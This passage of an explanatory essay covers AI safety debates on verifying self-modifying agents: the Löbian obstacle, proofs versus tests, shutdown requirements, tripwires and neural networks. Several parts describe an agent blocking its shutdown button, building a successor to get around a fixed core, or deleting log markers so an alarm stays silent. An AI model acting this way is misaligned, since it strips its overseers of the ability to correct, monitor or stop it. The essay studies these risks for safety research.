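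Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausibly brittle. They argued that the world changes all the time, and that a system that can't cope with change will break down long before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI in his example does cope with change. It can distinguish a smile from happiness, and it was its programmers, who had only a record of its behaviour, who misunderstood. He said that working is necessary for an AI to be safe, but not sufficient.

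His answer refutes the idea that a competent AI will also be safe, but tests can still be useful. The programmers could have given the AI a simulated smiley-face factory and watched what it did. That test would have revealed its goal if they had thought of the factory and the AI had treated the simulation like the real thing. The value of testing an AI before it becomes more capable therefore depends on how well people can foresee what it will be able to do. Yudkowsky doubted that they could foresee enough to establish even a 90% chance of success.

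### Errors that nothing corrects

Small risks add up over many modifications only if nothing repairs the damage. Yudkowsky thought repair was likely for beliefs and unlikely for values, because "reality bites back" only against beliefs. If a fault makes the parcel agent believe that a blocked road is clear, its van gets stuck, and the healthy parts of the agent can trace the mistake. If a fault makes the agent value burnt parcels, it burns them and records a high utility, so nothing it observes counts against the new value.

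Steinhardt replied that values could work more like beliefs. The agent might have a "meta-utility function", a rule for inferring from people's behaviour which utility function it should have. "Customers want their parcels burnt" would then be a belief, and complaints would be evidence against it. He also expected that a fault in this kind of inference would damage the agent's other inferences, and that somebody would notice the damage there.

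Yudkowsky accepted that observations could correct the agent's values in a design like Steinhardt's, but only because its programmers had written a rule that treated observations as evidence about those values. He guessed that finding the right rule was 10% of the work, and that the other 90% was building an AI in which the rule would keep working through self-improvement. Steinhardt's design makes many errors correctable, but it doesn't help with a modification to the rule itself, such as one that makes the agent infer what customers want from its own delivery log instead of from their complaints.

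### A person who edits himself a billion times

In an online exchange with Fallenstein, Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly well without formal proofs, and carry on after a wrong prediction. He asked why an AI should be different. Fallenstein asked him to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to become superintelligent while keeping his values. It would have to make billions of mostly small changes and judge each one by careful but imperfect human reasoning.

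Fallenstein expected this to go wrong in one of two ways. The emulation might accept changes that left it with very different values or stopped it from functioning. Or it might work out how much confidence each change required, find that ordinary reasoning couldn't provide it, and give up on most changes. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach that confidence.

Steinhardt didn't think the emulation captured their disagreement. He wanted a concrete case in which the Löbian obstacle caused trouble, and said that his experience with AI and program verification pointed the other way. He described how an agent could verify a rewrite using existing methods:

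1. The agent sorts all the situations it might face into a limited number of groups, such as "parcel in van" or "parcel on fire".
2. It draws an arrow from one group to another if the rewritten agent could get from any situation in the first to any situation in the second.
3. It follows the arrows. If no path from the present group leads to "parcel on fire", the rewrite will never burn a parcel.

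With 50 groups there are at most 2,500 arrows, which a computer can check easily. The arrows allow more behavior than can actually occur, so the agent will reject some safe rewrites.

Fallenstein replied that this works only for code the agent can examine in detail. The first version must also have grounds to trust the millionth version, which a far more intelligent version will design using principles the first doesn't understand. Nobody can draw arrows for code that doesn't exist yet, and a general proof that safe versions build only safe versions runs into the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein then asked whether Steinhardt expected to find another kind of reasoning, closer to human thought, that avoids the obstacle and is still reliable enough. Steinhardt said this was essentially his view.

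Neither side had much evidence. Steinhardt could not point to an informal method that fails less than once in many billions of uses, and the other side only assumed that an agent would make a billion changes. If an agent needs only 100 large changes, and each carries an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, it has a 99% chance of surviving them all. That level of risk is a much less demanding standard, though large changes may be harder to judge.

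### What a proof takes for granted

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard objected that proofs about the world offer only an illusion of certainty. Any such proof depends on prior probabilities that the agent has to assume. Suppose two agents have each seen a van cross a bridge safely 100 times. One began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. The other began by giving a probability of one half to the bridge never failing, and spread the other half evenly over the possible failure rates. By the rules of probability, the first agent can prove that the next crossing has a 1 in 102 chance of failure, and the second can give an equally valid proof that the chance is 1 in 10,404.

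The agent must also assume that its memory is reliable. Hibbard accepted proof in pure mathematics but objected to relying on it for statements about what the agent itself will do, because the agent runs on physical hardware and the laws of physics may never be completely settled. He therefore wanted designers to estimate the risk of failure and reduce it. In his design, the agent starts by watching while safe substitutes act for it, and takes over only when the estimated error in its model of the world is small enough. Its designers then make it try out self-improvements so that it learns their effects, and only later let it choose its own. If it can't prove that a new algorithm is correct, it tests the algorithm on samples until the risk falls below a set limit.

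Yudkowsky's distinction between the world and the reasoning answers part of this objection. Engineers already prove things about transistors, which behave much more predictably than bridges. If each proof about a rewrite has a 1 in a trillion chance of being worthless because of a hardware error, the total risk over a billion rewrites is at most 0.1%. But the proof might establish only that the new planner calculates expected utility correctly from the agent's probabilities, and if those probabilities are wrong, the planner can still send the van into the river.

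People can also make mistakes in proofs. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay by Sotala and a co-author about MIRI under its earlier name, warned that a proof of Friendliness might be wrong, and that the finished program would contain compromises the proof did not cover. A research assistant in cryptography added an example from that field, a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it. Proof-checking software can catch an invalid step, but not a false premise.

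Hibbard also argued that an agent can avoid the Löbian obstacle by doing without theories about infinitely many numbers, because the universe can hold only a finite amount of information. He put that amount at no more than 10^124 bits over the next trillion years. For example, a theory might have only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with addition that wraps around so that 2 + 1 = 0. Checking nine sums is enough to find out whether every number x has a partner y with x + y = 0. A finite check can settle any statement in such a theory, and the theory can't contain a contradiction.

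Hibbard acknowledged, though, that no agent could check every case in a theory the size of the universe. It would have to look for shorter proofs and might not find them. Like a limit on proof length, finiteness makes an impossible proof possible, but how much computation the proof would take is unknown.

### Stating the right property

The 2013 meeting produced a good example of how hard it is to choose what to prove. Yudkowsky asked for an agent that pursues a goal, can rewrite itself and has no reason to get rid of its own shutdown button. Steinhardt offered several formal versions of the requirement:

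| Requirement | What remains wrong |
|---|---|
| Whenever a certain input is 1, the machine stops within 1,000 operations | The agent can build another machine without this feature |
| The agent gets as much utility as it can while always obeying the shutdown signal | The agent can put a hand over the button so that the signal never comes |
| The agent also may not interfere with anyone's plans to send the signal | Somebody has to define interference, so that the agent blocks a meteorite but not a programmer |

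An engineer could prove that an agent meets either of the first two requirements and still be unable to switch it off. Steinhardt agreed that the agent in the second row would cover the button. He thought the full problem depended on several other problems, including how to describe an agent as part of its surroundings, and he would have worked on those first.

Tests have an advantage over proofs because they can reveal that a requirement was wrong even if no one has defined the problem beforehand. For example, an engineer who tries to press the shutdown button and finds the agent blocking it learns that the requirement was wrong without first having to define interference. This only helps with problems that appear while the engineer can still act on them.

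Hibbard noted another difficulty with requirements an agent must satisfy exactly. The rule "Do not kill any humans or allow them to be killed" may be impossible to obey if the agent can save a hitman's victim only by killing the hitman. An agent that acts only when it can prove it will obey the rule would then have no permitted action. The designer could ask the agent to minimize deaths instead, but a real agent can do this only approximately, which makes it much harder to prove anything about its behaviour.

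### Whether a fixed core is enough

If the evaluator never changes, the agent doesn't have to prove that a new evaluator is trustworthy. Karnofsky favoured an even simpler design, an AI that works like Google Maps. It would calculate and display a plan, and people would decide whether to follow it.

Yudkowsky granted that a planner which never modified itself would avoid the problems of self-modification, but he thought this removed only part of the work. As an example, he noted that it took about 30 years of mathematics and programming to show that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position. The people who did it wrote new programs without modifying their own brains. A planner capable of such work would also have to write programs, and one of them could be a more powerful agent. In the meeting he worried that people might ask for a malaria cure and get a design containing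 a small AI, with a harmless label that nobody investigated.

Hibbard's design has a fixed core program and no actions that edit it directly. He admitted the agent could still get around this restriction by building a second agent, so the designer has to make sure the agent has no motive to change its core. Demski has made a similar point about AIs that never get permission to modify themselves. If an AI would remove its safety features given the chance, its builders are in effect fighting it and have to keep denying it that chance.

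A fixed core is enough for agents that can't build a capable successor or don't want to. For other agents, the designer still has to prove or test something about what the agent will want.

### Waiting for better tools

Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for anyone to solve by pure theory, and that researchers should wait until they had more advanced AI to experiment on. Yudkowsky asked how exactly people would supervise such an AI, since its explanations might be too long to follow and blocking one harmful strategy would leave it many others.

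According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Amodei thought much of the disagreement depended on transparency, meaning how easily people can see what an AI is doing internally. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. With enough transparency, an engineer could read the smile-maker's goal from its internals instead of guessing it from 10,000 tests.

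Sotala's essay argued for imperfect methods with a numerical example. In the example, a theoretical programme has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, while a rougher programme has a 40% chance of producing a method that works 40% of the time. The rougher programme therefore has the better overall chance of a good outcome, at 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky rejected the assumption that the rough method would work 40% of the time. He argued that a method with a separate risk at every modification would almost certainly fail over a billion of them, and that people content with a rough method would never examine it closely enough to notice. With the other figures unchanged, the rougher programme is better as long as its method works more than 25% of the time, so the comparison depends on whether the risks compound.

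Another commenter wanted several layers of protection, so that a mistake in a proof would not be fatal. Three layers that each have a 10% chance of failing would all fail only 1 time in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if a single flaw defeated all three. Critics of the idea expected a superhuman agent to find such a flaw. Yudkowsky did want tripwires, pieces of code that raise an alarm if the agent starts to plan a deception, but only as a fallback. He thought an alarm should make the builders abandon the whole design, and that it would be suicidal to fix the immediate problem and declare the AI safe again. An alarm can also stay silent because the agent has changed what the alarm receives, as the agent that deleted its log markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments illustrates on a small scale.

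### Trained neural networks

By 2013 Yudkowsky already described the Löbian obstacle as a precise problem to start on, not a major barrier to AI, and he thought a later theory might avoid it entirely. Demski has since lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem. In comments on the plan for his 2025 tiling project, he said that results about probabilistic agents could be strong enough without it. He no longer wanted an agent to prove every action safe. He thought researchers should instead prove properties of the whole system, including that they tile, and check what happens when the assumptions are only roughly true.

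The theorem Demski wants is about an agent that relies on probabilities, and the Statistical Gödel Machine relies on a proved limit on how often its tests mislead it. In both cases people supply the proof in advance and the agent then acts on uncertain evidence, which changes where the two camps differ.

Neural networks pose a more basic difficulty. Training adjusts a huge collection of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody writes a utility function or an evaluator that a theorem could refer to. An engineer can prove that a new network will finish its calculation within a time limit, but nobody knows how to express "its goal is still for parcels to arrive" as a statement about those numbers. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that parts of an opaque system might be useful in a Friendly AI, but that one probably could not add a Friendly architecture on top of a finished system.

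A reader suggested to Demski that researchers could assume a fixed learning procedure and let it produce very powerful systems. Current deep learning fits this description, because the training program stays the same while the network changes. Demski was pessimistic because, if nobody knows what algorithm a network has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. A theorem about what training eventually converges to would not help either, because convergence would take too long.

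Demski's own results are not yet an alternative to testing. He wrote that tiling theorems were still far from yielding non-obvious practical advice, and that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing them. He still thinks people could eventually use the theory to judge when they are justified in trusting an AI. For that, it would have to cover people who are unsure of their own values, whereas in a standard model of an AI that learns values from a human, the human already knows them.
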